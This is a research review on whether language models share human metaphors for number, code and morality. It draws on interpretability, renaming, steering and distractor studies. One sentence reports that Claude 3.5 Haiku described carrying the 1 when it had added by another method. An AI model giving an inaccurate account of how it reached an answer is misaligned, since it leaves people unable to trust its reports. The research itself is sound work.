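*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about the calendar by adding numbers rather than by moving around a circle of months. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition uses circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but none with a period of 12.

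The best evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When the researchers moved the activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Sometimes it answered 114, as one would expect from a code that repeats every hundred and represents the hundreds digit poorly. When they moved the activations for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. The model also seemed to compute the correct sum for some questions it got wrong. For questions such as "twenty months after October", moving the activations into an ordinary sum often produced the correct total of 30, so the mistake came in converting the total back to a month.

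Feucht and colleagues traced the addition largely to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The same neurons also work on months, weekdays and hours, where about 17 of them seem to apply separate weights to each of the two numbers and multiply the results. The formula for rotation needs such products, although the researchers don't claim to have found it in the neurons.

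The circle of months is still in the model. Probes found it at the word "August" throughout the layers, and a circle for the answer in the late layers. But the month circle was missing at the position and layer where the model did the sum, so seeing only the circle would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the model works out dates.

Of the four levels of inheritance, this is a clear case of shared representation and of causal use in a broad sense, because the model reasons about months with the mechanism it uses for numbers. It isn't a spatial metaphor, since the source domain is number. Moving activations between the two domains worked in both directions, which suggests a shared mechanism for addition rather than a one-way dependence. The finding covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

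### Turning compared with collecting and walking

None of Lakoff and Núñez's four activities resembles addition on a circle. When people combine collections, join objects, lay sticks end to end or walk further along a path, the result is bigger, longer or further away. On the circle of ten, adding 8 to 7 gives 5, and no point on the circle is larger than another. The straight part of the helix looks more like a path, but it contributed little to the sums in GPT-J.

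Lakoff and Núñez do use turning, though for multiplication, as in the half-turn for −1. There is a mathematical connection between the two. In complex numbers, a point on a circle is e^(2πia/T), and

e^(2πia/T) × e^(2πib/T) = e^(2πi(a+b)/T).

The model adds two numbers by multiplying their points on the circle. Mathematicians have known this relationship for centuries, but people would not learn it from everyday experience of counting pebbles or walking along paths.

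Nobody has shown that the model's circles for numbers share anything with its representation of literal turning, such as the movement of a wheel or a clock hand. Researchers would need to show this to support the idea that the model has a bodily metaphor of its own, in which adding is turning. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the "Clock" algorithm, but that name is the researchers' metaphor and isn't evidence of one in the model.

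The comparison with people is also limited because Lakoff and Núñez's claim is about what gives arithmetic its meaning, not how people calculate. An adult who adds 27 and 48 probably remembers that 7 and 8 make 15 and carries the 1, without picturing any objects. A model could likewise calculate with circles and still use a spatial metaphor when it explains what a negative number is. Its explanations may not match its calculations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

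No one has shown that models use literal space to judge the size of numbers. Cacioli's experiments come close, because they found a logarithmic scale for both numbers and lengths in the same models. But Cacioli took the direction from numbers and used it only on questions about numbers. A further experiment could take a direction from lengths, all in metres, and test whether it changes a model's answer about which of two plain numbers is larger. It could then test whether a direction from numbers changes the model's answers about length. If models use a spatial metaphor, length should affect number more than number affects length, as with time.

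### Models that do research mathematics

The detailed studies of addition used models with six to eight billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models now do research mathematics, but no one seems to have published an account of how they represent the objects they reason about. Most are closed, so outside researchers can't examine their activations, just as Yuchi's team could not probe GPT-4.1.

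Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, which may use several methods to add and can write out a calculation or run a program instead of doing the sum internally. Research mathematics also involves little arithmetic. Lakoff and Núñez's more ambitious claims are about ideas such as infinity, which they say people understand by imagining that an endless process has a final result. A model that proves theorems about infinite sets might represent them this way, or it might rely on the formal rules alone. Its proofs could be correct in either case, so we can't tell from them which it does.

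## Code: stacks, trees and positions in text

Like a proof, a program follows formal rules, which a person or a model could apply without metaphor, but programmers still talk about code in physical terms. They put data on a stack, climb a tree from a child to its parent, fetch a file and kill a process. Some of these words are little more than labels, but others help people predict what a program will do.

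### Which words carry inferences

A variable's scope is the part of a program in which its name works. If a function creates a variable called `total`, code outside the function can't use it. Programmers say that the variable isn't visible from outside, as if the function were a closed box. Someone shut in a box can't see out, but code inside a function can usually use variables from outside it, so a programmer who reasoned only from the comparison would get this second rule wrong.

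Most of the other common terms are also right about some things and wrong about others.

| Term | An inference that works | An inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | The last item on is the first one off, as with plates | It grows upwards (on most processors, the stack of function calls grows towards lower memory addresses) |
| Tree | Cutting off a branch removes everything on it | The root is at the bottom (programmers draw it at the top) |
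| Parent | A parent's parent is an ancestor | Every child has two parents (in a tree, it has one) |
| Fetch | The program ends up with what it asked for | The thing is no longer where it was |
| Kill | The process stops | It has no choice (the ordinary Unix command sends a request, which a process can ignore) |

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that describing jobs as waiting in a queue makes a program easier to follow and lets programmers use an existing mathematical theory. That is true, but the theory applies because the jobs arrive and wait in order, whatever they are called. Murphy proposed this kind of similarity between domains as an alternative to metaphor.

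Blackwell (2006), in *Metaphors we Program By*, studied the English documentation of three Java packages, the largest of which ran to about 20,000 lines. He found plenty of spatial imagery, such as programs that contain things, execution that travels through a landscape and data that flows. He had expected this imagery to dominate, but social language was at least as important. The documentation describes parts of a program as owning and trading data, obeying laws, giving instructions and holding beliefs.

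The proportions are rough, because Blackwell classified the words without a second coder and counted those in the largest package out of context. He also excluded about 80 textbook terms, such as "stream", as conventional jargon, and some of these were well-established spatial words. Still, if models understand code through metaphor, they may draw on what they have learned about people as much as about space.

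### Spatial skill and the programmer's brain

If programmers reason with spatial metaphors, people with strong spatial skills might also be good with code. Bouraffa, Fuhrmann and Maalej (2023), in *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension*, cite a study in which students who did better on a test of mental rotation finished a code comprehension task faster. In their own experiment, twenty developers traced features and bugs through an app of about 15,000 lines, some using ordinary tabs and others using a canvas on which they could arrange the files freely. Neither the canvas nor the developers' memory for sequences of positions had a significant effect on how well they did.

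With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two studies may also have measured different things. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) criticizes researchers for usually defining comprehension by the tasks they use, and reports that different measures of it mostly don't correlate.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Neural Representations of Data Structure Manipulation using fMRI and fNIRS*, looked for a connection in the brain between manipulating data structures and mentally rotating objects. They recruited 76 students and analysed fMRI scans from 30 and infrared cap readings from another 40. In some trials, the students saw a list, an array or a tree and chose the result of an operation, such as inserting an element. In others, they decided which of two drawings showed a rotated version of a three-dimensional object.

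In the scans, 95% of the small volumes into which the brain was divided showed no significant difference between the tree tasks and mental rotation. Several regions responded more strongly to rotation, but none responded more strongly to trees. Of the 72 students who answered a survey afterwards, 70% reported no similarity between rotating a tree and rotating an object.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of the brain has no special role in either task, and finding no significant difference does not show that two responses are equal. The students also looked at pictures, compared two options and pressed a button in both tasks. Huang and colleagues did not include an equally hard task without spatial content, so the overlap might come from concentrating on any difficult problem.

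Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, favour that explanation. They scanned 24 people reading Python, a text-based language, and 19 reading ScratchJr, in which children program by arranging pictures. Participants predicted what a program would do, or solved the same problem described in ordinary sentences. Code produced strong responses in areas on both sides of the brain that are active during many kinds of demanding tasks. The language areas responded much less to code than to sentences, and they responded to ScratchJr no more than to meaningless words.

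Every brain area that responded to code, apart from visual ones, also responded when people memorized the positions of squares. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to general abilities such as working memory, since earlier research found that these areas are not specialized for space. Their own experiment can't distinguish general abilities from spatial ones, because they used the same memory task to locate the general areas. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020), a study of 15 programmers with at least five years' experience, helps distinguish them. It found that brain activity during code reading overlapped with activity during formal logic, and to a lesser degree mathematics, but not with the language network.

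Together, these studies give little reason to think that programmers depend on specifically spatial parts of the brain. They don't rule out conceptual metaphor, which need not involve those parts, as Casasanto argues.

### Syntax trees in a model's activations

Before running a program, a computer represents the program's grammatical structure as a syntax tree. In `a * (b + c)`, the multiplication is at the top of the tree and the addition is one level down. *AST-Probe* (2022) recovers such trees from the activations of models trained on code.

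In *DeepCodeProbe* (2024), researchers use a standard tool to build the true tree, then convert it into three lists, one for its shape and two for its labels, with enough information to rebuild it. The probe projects the model's activations onto a smaller subspace and predicts the lists from it. The researchers repeat this for every layer, and accurate predictions show that a layer contains the tree.

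The depth of an item in a syntax tree is the number of steps from the root, and it would be the same if programmers drew trees sideways. Even a perfect result on tree depth would therefore not involve physical height or depth. To show that a model has the spatial metaphor as well as the tree structure, researchers would have to connect its representation of tree depth with its representation of physical up and down.

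### Changing the names

A variable's name usually has no effect on how a program runs, so researchers can change the words without changing the structure. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced names with neutral placeholders such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated program. They then asked models to choose between a correct description of the code and a description of the unrelated program.

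Llama 3 70B chose correctly 98.6% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, but only 73.3% with borrowed names. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, close to chance. The borrowed names led the models to the wrong description, which is worse than just removing a clue.

Renaming variables had almost no effect when the code itself made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type, such as number or text, was clear from the surrounding lines. Renaming them changed accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant.

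In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), models had to predict a program's exact output, which doesn't depend on names. The table shows their accuracy on 96 solutions to programming contest problems.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
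| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Names that were hard to tell apart reduced performance the most in every model, and misleading names often reduced it less than placeholders did, so much of the loss seems to come from losing track of which variable is which. Memory also plays a part. When the researchers gave the programs new inputs, GPT-4o produced the answer for the old input in 13 cases with the original names but in only two with misleading ones, apparently because familiar names helped it recall an answer it had seen before.

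*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small open models with 50 computer science students on the same 20 programs. Misleading names reduced the best model's accuracy from 64% to 52%. The most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that experts rely on structure. But these percentages seem to come from only a few dozen answers, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

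Most of these models are old, but bad names can affect newer ones too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when asked to make scrambled code readable.

None of these experiments tests metaphor. The name `compute_max` is false for a function that adds numbers, but it doesn't describe one domain in terms of another.

### Finding the end of a line

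Many documents in a model's training data, including source code and old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to compute from the tokens alone how much room is left. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long so far, ending with "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

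The model first estimates how many characters the line already has. It does this with attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Several heads in the first layer use the last line break as a marker and, in effect, multiply the number of tokens since then by about four, the average token length. They then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The sum of five heads gives a good estimate, though no single head is accurate. Heads in the second layer improve the estimate.

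The resulting counts lie in order along a twisting curve that sits almost entirely within six dimensions of the activations. Ten features divide the curve, each active over a range of counts. The ranges widen as the counts rise, much as people find large numbers harder to tell apart on the mental number line.

At each line break, the model also stores the width of the line that just ended. Other heads compare this width with the current character count. They rotate the two curves so that a count matches a slightly larger width, which produces a strong signal when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish five remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line.

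Finally, the model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions. If we plotted one quantity on each axis of a graph, a straight line would separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a boundary of this kind to average activations, and it distinguished real line breaks from other positions fairly well (0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

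Interventions confirmed that the model uses these representations. Removing the six dimensions damaged predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line. In later work, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a character-count subspace increased line-breaking error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on 150-character lines.

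Gurnee and colleagues also created something like an optical illusion. The symbols "@@" appear in records of code changes, where they can mark a new place to start counting. When the researchers inserted them into the aluminum example without making the line longer, some of the counting heads attended to them as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive tended to come from code.

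### Is text the model's own space?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the counting features to place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular location. They compare the features for remaining room to boundary cells, which respond to the distance from a wall. They also suggest thinking of the model's early layers as perceiving text. A stream of text has some properties of a physical space, including order, distance and edges, and a model constantly processes positions in it.

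If so, a model might have a source domain of its own. Grady traced "more is up" to a regular pairing of height and quantity in experience. Python programs pair nesting with distance from the left margin just as regularly, because a block of code inside another must be indented further, usually by four spaces. A model could learn "further in is further right" from this, though nobody seems to have tested the idea.

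The curves in the model's representations of position are not evidence that it inherited a spatial metaphor. Gurnee and colleagues show that points with no connection to text form similar ripples when a simulation packs them into a few dimensions and keeps neighbours close together. The evidence that the model tracks its position in a line is strong, but that task really is about position. A metaphor would require the model to reuse those representations for something other than position. Text also lacks much of what bodies provide, such as weight, effort, and an up and down that matter when something falls.

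### A test with stacks and queues

No published study seems to have tested directly whether models use spatial knowledge to understand code. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closest. Its probes recovered some spatial information from models' activations, explaining at most 40% of the variation. The representations for relations, orientation and coordinates had little in common, and the models' answers depended only weakly on them. If a model doesn't use the same representation for several spatial tasks, it seems less likely to use one for both space and code.

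An experiment could start with a program that stores items and always removes the newest first. Versions of the program would differ only in their names. If the program adds 4, 7 and 9, then removes one item, the correct answer is 9 in every version.

| Version | Name for adding | Name for removing | Answer the names suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | `put_on_top` | `take_from_top` | 9 |
| Nonsense | `dax` | `wug` | None |
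| Misleading metaphor | `join_back` | `leave_front` | 4 |
| Plain | `add` | `take_newest` | 9 |

Current models would find three items too easy, so the real programs should have dozens of steps. The models should answer without writing out their reasoning or running the code. If the queue names make a model answer 4, it has drawn a specific inference from them, whereas scattered wrong answers would suggest confusion. The plain version gives the same information as the spatial one without mentioning space. If it helps just as much, the spatial names were useful only because they were informative.

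Accuracy can't show whether the model drew on physical space, since "top" may have a separate meaning in code. Researchers could next compare two directions in the model's activations, one for call depth and one for physical height. Call depth is the number of functions that have started but not finished. If `main` calls `load` and `load` calls `read`, the depth is three while `read` is running. Researchers could find the call depth direction from programs with nonsense names, and the height direction from sentences about lamps in attics and cellars.

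In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.016 (1/√4096) of zero, so even a modest match between the directions for height and call depth would exceed chance. But height and call depth are both quantities, so the match might come from a general representation of "more". Researchers should check whether directions for weight or brightness match call depth equally well.

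Programmers use conflicting metaphors for function calls, which makes it possible to test whether a model uses physical height or only a general sense of "more". They say that each new call goes on top of the stack, but also that it takes them a level deeper. If the model uses physical height, a new call should move its activations upwards when the prompt describes a stack and downwards when it describes levels of depth. If it uses a general sense of "more", the activations should move in the same direction both times.

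In the last step, steering, researchers would add the height direction to the model's representation of the running function's name and ask the model how many functions are unfinished. They would then add the call-depth direction to its representation of the word "lamp" and ask how high the lamp is. If the model uses height as a metaphor for call depth, the height direction should change its answers about call depth more than the call-depth direction changes its answers about height, after adjusting for how strongly each direction works in its own domain.

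The same method could test whether text plays the role for a model that physical space plays for people. Researchers would use ordinary prose to find a direction that represents position in a line, then add it to the model's activations while the model reads a C program with all its indentation removed, since C doesn't require any. If the model then judged the code to be more deeply nested, it would have a spatial mapping that came from the layout of text rather than from a body.

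## Morality: disgust, cleanliness and condemnation

People often talk about wrongdoing as if it were dirty. English speakers refer to dirty money, clean hands and filthy lies. *Keeping Morality "on the Straight" and Never "on the Bend"* lists similar idioms in Chinese. One describes corrupt officials as dirty, and another compares a person of good character to clear ice and clean jade.

Lakoff and Johnson count purity among the main metaphors for morality. In this metaphor, a wrong act is a stain, which can spread by contact, as when honest people won't touch dirty money, and can be washed off. If people use the metaphor to reason and not just to talk, washing their hands might relieve their guilt or change how they judge others.

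A related claim is that disgust, which keeps people away from rotten food, excrement and corpses, is also involved in morality. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes two theories of how this came about. In these theories, disgust began either as a reflex for spitting out bitter and possibly poisonous food or as a way to avoid disease, and later extended to people who behave badly. Neither theory requires anyone to understand wrongdoing as dirt, because disgust at a bad smell could influence a moral judgement without that metaphor. Experiments on disgust are therefore less direct evidence for conceptual metaphor than experiments on washing.

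### Washing away guilt

Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported in 2006 that guilt makes people want to wash. In one experiment, people copied out a first-person story about either sabotaging or helping a colleague. Those who copied the sabotage story rated soap and other cleaning products as more desirable. Brian Earp and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2014 with larger samples in Britain, the United States and India, and found no reliable effect in any of the three countries.

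Simone Schnall and two colleagues reasoned that cleanliness might also make other people's misdeeds seem less serious. In 2008 they had 40 people unscramble sentences, and half of these people got sentences containing words about cleanliness. They showed another 43 people a disgusting film clip, and some of them then washed their hands. In both experiments, the cleanliness group judged six misdeeds more leniently. David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the experiments in 2014 with 208 and 126 people and found no effect.

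Schnall objected that the new participants had judged the misdeeds too harshly for an effect to show. According to *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, 41% of their ratings were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original study. This objection is weak because cleanliness should lower the ratings, and top ratings can still fall. It has some merit, though, because someone who finds an act far worse than the scale allows could soften a little and still give the top score. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* proposes instead that the effect depends on how much effort people put into their answers.

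Spike Lee and Norbert Schwarz have defended cleansing effects by arguing that washing separates people from their past in general, not only from guilt. *Cognitions about bodily purity attenuate stress perception* lists some of the evidence for this "clean slate" effect. After washing their hands, people felt less need to justify a past choice, acted as if they had washed off good or bad luck, and were more optimistic after failing at a task. Lee and Schwarz set out the full theory in 2021, with a statistical summary of the experiments. Robert Ross and colleagues replied that selective publication and flexible analysis had probably inflated the results, and that preregistered replications had found no effect.

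The direction of the effect also varies between studies. Schnall's participants became more lenient after washing, but *Keeping Morality “on the Straight”* cites a study in which washing made people's judgements of social issues harsher. In *Hand Washing Induces a Clean Slate Effect in Moral Judgments* (Kaspar, Krapp and König, 2015), people who rated good and bad scenes twice gave more extreme ratings the second time, unless they had washed their hands in between. Lee and Schwarz's account can explain this as a reset, but a theory that fits more lenient, harsher and more moderate judgements is hard to refute.

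*Dirty deeds and dirty bodies* (Schaefer, Rotte and colleagues, 2015) tested a more specific prediction, that people want to clean the body part they used to do wrong. Participants acted out scenarios and then rated products. They rated mouthwash as especially desirable after lying by voicemail, and hand wash after lying in writing. This would be good evidence for the stain metaphor if a large direct replication found it too.

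### Bitter drinks and bad smells

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the earliest experiment on disgust and moral judgement in 2005. They hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take" or "often". The participants judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained their word. Schnall, Haidt and others later got similar results with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk and the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*, although the desk and the film affected only people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

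Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation (0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones). When they corrected the published figure for results that seemed to be missing from the literature, it fell to −0.01. The effect was about the same size for offences against purity, such as eating a dead pet, as for other offences. It was strongest when the disgust came from a taste or a smell.

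That made the taste experiment, which had the most dramatic result, an obvious one to repeat. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a shot of water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive aid, while they judged six of Wheatley and Haidt's stories. One was about a man who eats his dead dog and another about a politician who takes bribes. Those who drank the bitters judged the stories more harshly than those who drank water, by more than a standard deviation.

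Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), combined 11 replications in which a total of 1,137 people drank bitters, water or fruit punch and judged moral wrongness. Participants found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.4 for water. But their average wrongness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. In one analysis, the difference between bitters and water was statistically significant, which might have looked like a small effect of disgust if the replications had not included fruit punch.

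Other studies also leave it unclear whether disgust has an effect of its own. Trevor Case and colleagues showed people disgusting, neutral or merely unpleasant pictures and found no difference in their moral judgements. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which several other arousing emotions made judgements harsher, as disgust did. Only one of the studies they describe clearly suggests that disgust has a distinct effect. The sound of vomiting made people judge offences against purity more harshly, while an irritating noise made them judge harm and unfairness more harshly.

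A study of a different metaphor has the same problem. English and Korean speakers both say that guilt pricks the conscience. *Is Prick of Conscience Associated With the Sensation of Physical Prick?* (Ku, Lee and Lee, 2020) reports that Koreans judged misdeeds more harshly after a real finger prick. But the study compared the prick only with a control condition, not with another kind of pain, so pain in general could explain the result.

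People who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgements. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. However, *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (Landy and Piazza, 2019) found that sensitivity to many kinds of feeling predicts extreme judgements about many kinds of thing, so the link may have little to do with disgust or morality in particular. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) describes the debate as unresolved and raises the possibility that "moral disgust" is only a way of talking, in which case a language model could learn everything about it from text.

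### Disgust by prompt and by steering

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether disgust makes language models more condemning. Schwarz, who defended the cleansing effects, is a co-author. The study used Qwen3 (4B and 8B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), and two versions of Olmo 3 7B. Qwen3 can answer directly or, in what the paper calls thinking mode, write out its reasoning first. One version of Olmo 3 also reasons first.

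They induced disgust by prompting the model to pretend to feel it, usually with examples, or by steering. They found the steering direction by training a probe on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion.

Tak and colleagues then gave the models short stories about harm, unfairness and violations of purity, including the six that Eskine's participants had judged. For each story, the models rated their agreement with five statements. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and those for harm and consequences into a harm score.

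Disgust increased condemnation with both methods. The models still condemned more harmful acts more strongly, and this pattern held up best in the models that reasoned first. Disgust therefore seems to have made the models judge all the acts more harshly without replacing harm as a basis for their judgements.

The stain metaphor most naturally predicts that disgust would affect purity more than harm or unfairness. Tak and colleagues' results don't show whether it did, because they pooled the three kinds of story. They also compared disgust only with a neutral condition when they measured condemnation, so a model steered towards sadness or fear might have condemned the same acts just as strongly. In another task, in which the models could reject an unfair share of some money, sadness and disgust both tended to make rejection more common.

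Another problem is that the steering direction comes from Reddit comments, where people often call behaviour disgusting out of anger, without feeling nauseated. A direction that separates such comments from neutral ones probably already contains some moral condemnation, so adding it would increase condemnation even in a model that did not link wrongdoing with physical filth.

Thinking mode mattered more clearly in a task about legal blame. When the models reasoned first, steering them towards anger tended to make them blame and punish wrongdoers more, as anger does in people. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and disappeared or reversed in others.

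The written reasoning also shows how the prompts can work. In one example, Qwen3 4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save either three or five. The gamble is better whatever the outcome, but the prompt had told the model to pretend to be afraid. After going back and forth, it reasoned that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty and chose to save one life. It applied a general idea about fear to a case where a frightened person who understood the question would probably still take the gamble.

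### Unpleasant passages before moral questions

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short passage before a moral question and linked the two with the word "later". They did not ask the models to feel anything. They took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant passages from a collection of stories that people had rated for pleasantness, and rewrote them so that the events happened to "you". In a pleasant one, you make breakfast on a Saturday and read the newspaper. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station, and you try not to show how sick you feel.

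One set of questions asked what each model would do in 687 situations with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Another asked whether 500 everyday actions by other people were good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability the models gave to each answer.

| Model | Answer | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
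| Gemma 3 4B | Does the right thing | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Does the right thing | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Does the right thing | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Does the right thing | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Calls the action wrong | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Calls the action wrong | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
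| Qwen3 4B | Calls the action wrong | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Calls the action wrong | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

Llama's fall from 96% to 66% is the largest change in any model's own choices, but the neutral passages alone lowered the figure by 21 points on average. Most of the drop therefore came from adding an irrelevant passage of any kind, and only about nine points came from the passage being unpleasant.

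The models' judgements of other people changed much more. GPT-4.1 almost always chose the right action for itself whatever it had read, but its probability of calling someone else's action wrong rose from 55% to 87%. The two tests differed in other ways, so this doesn't necessarily mean that models judge others less steadily than they choose for themselves. The questions about the models' own choices had obvious answers. For the judgements of others, Shaw and colleagues also moved the passage to the general instructions that come before the question.

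A repeat of the experiment on models' own choices used pictures, such as a photograph of garbage, and found weaker effects. The fairest comparison is within a single model. An unpleasant passage reduced Llama 3.2 11B's probability of doing the right thing by 6.9 percentage points, and an unpleasant picture reduced it by 2.6. For Gemma 3 4B, the reductions were 2.1 and 1.4 points.

On longer dilemmas, unpleasant passages did not consistently make the models' judgments harsher or more lenient. Shaw and colleagues used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. After an unpleasant passage, Qwen3 4B became more lenient, with its probability of blaming only the person who wrote the post falling from 55% to 37%. GPT-4.1's probability rose from 8% to 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shaw and colleagues suggest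 that the long posts already contain so much irrelevant detail that adding another passage has a less predictable effect.

They also used a classifier to detect which moral values, including purity, the models mentioned when explaining these verdicts. If passages about filth worked by making the models think of wrongdoing as impure, the models should have mentioned purity more often, but unpleasant passages had no meaningful effect on how often they mentioned any of the values. This is only modest evidence against the metaphor, because the verdicts on these posts didn't shift consistently either, and the unpleasant passages were not chosen for being disgusting.

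### Why models might show more of an effect than people

The comparison with people is clearest for judgements of others. After unpleasant passages, GPT-4.1's probability of answering "wrong" was 86.5%, compared with 61.2% after neutral ones. The odds of that answer are therefore 0.865/0.135 ≈ 6.4 in the first case and 0.612/0.388 ≈ 1.6 in the second, a ratio of about 4.1. A standard formula converts a ratio of odds into standard deviations:

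d = (√3/π) × ln(4.1) ≈ 0.8.

This figure is rough because it treats one model's average probabilities as if they were many people's answers. Still, it is several times the 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin found before correcting for missing results, and it is closer to the effect in Eskine's original experiment than to the combined result of the 11 replications.

The models' own choices also differ from people's. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) reports three experiments with 1,239 people in which disgust had no effect on how ethically they behaved. But Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the model in the table, did the right thing with a probability of 99% after a neutral passage and 88% after an unpleasant one.

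Models may show these effects because they have learned the published claims. This is plausible for Tak and colleagues' stories, because six of them come from Wheatley and Haidt and have appeared in several famous studies. Tak and colleagues suggest something similar for their task about unfair shares, where the effects of emotion are well known. But the failed replications are public too, and a model that had accurately learned the whole literature should show almost no effect. The published claims also don't explain why an unpleasant passage made Qwen3 more lenient towards people on Reddit.

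Wording is another possible cause. English speakers call both drains and crimes "foul", "filthy" and "disgusting", so a passage about a foul smell could make a harsh verdict more likely without any reasoning about morality. In the questions about other people's actions, the models answered with a letter, and Shaw and colleagues assigned the letters to the verdicts at random. The passage therefore can't have worked just by making "wrong" a more probable next token. It must have affected the model's choice of verdict, possibly through general associations between unpleasant words and disapproval.

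A third explanation is that the models are predicting what a character would do. Shaw and colleagues found that letting Qwen3 4B reason first did not reduce the effect much. In one case, after a passage about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, the model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. A model trained on many stories in which a bad day leads to bad behaviour may continue this one in the same way. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect either.

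People seem to respond differently when they know where a feeling comes from. Schnall's team had participants plunge an arm into a disgusting, gooey substance and found no effect on their moral judgements, and suggested that people discounted the disgust because its source was so obvious. Tak and colleagues note that emotion affects people's judgements more when its source is not obvious, whereas their prompts state the emotion outright. In most of their tasks, those prompts still produced larger shifts than steering did. A model that exaggerates an effect when people would discount it is probably responding to a description of the emotion.

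### Separating disgust from unpleasantness

Shaw and colleagues sorted their passages only by how pleasant they were, so we can't tell whether the passage about the man who smelled of urine had more effect than an equally unpleasant one with nothing dirty in it. A better test would use pairs of passages that people rate as equally unpleasant. One might describe clearing a blocked drain, and the other waiting for a bus in freezing rain with a toothache. If the drain passage makes a model's judgements harsher than the toothache passage does, mainly for offences against purity, disgust has an effect of its own. If both passages have the same effect, and also lower the model's ratings of an essay or a restaurant, the cause is probably a general shift towards negative ratings.

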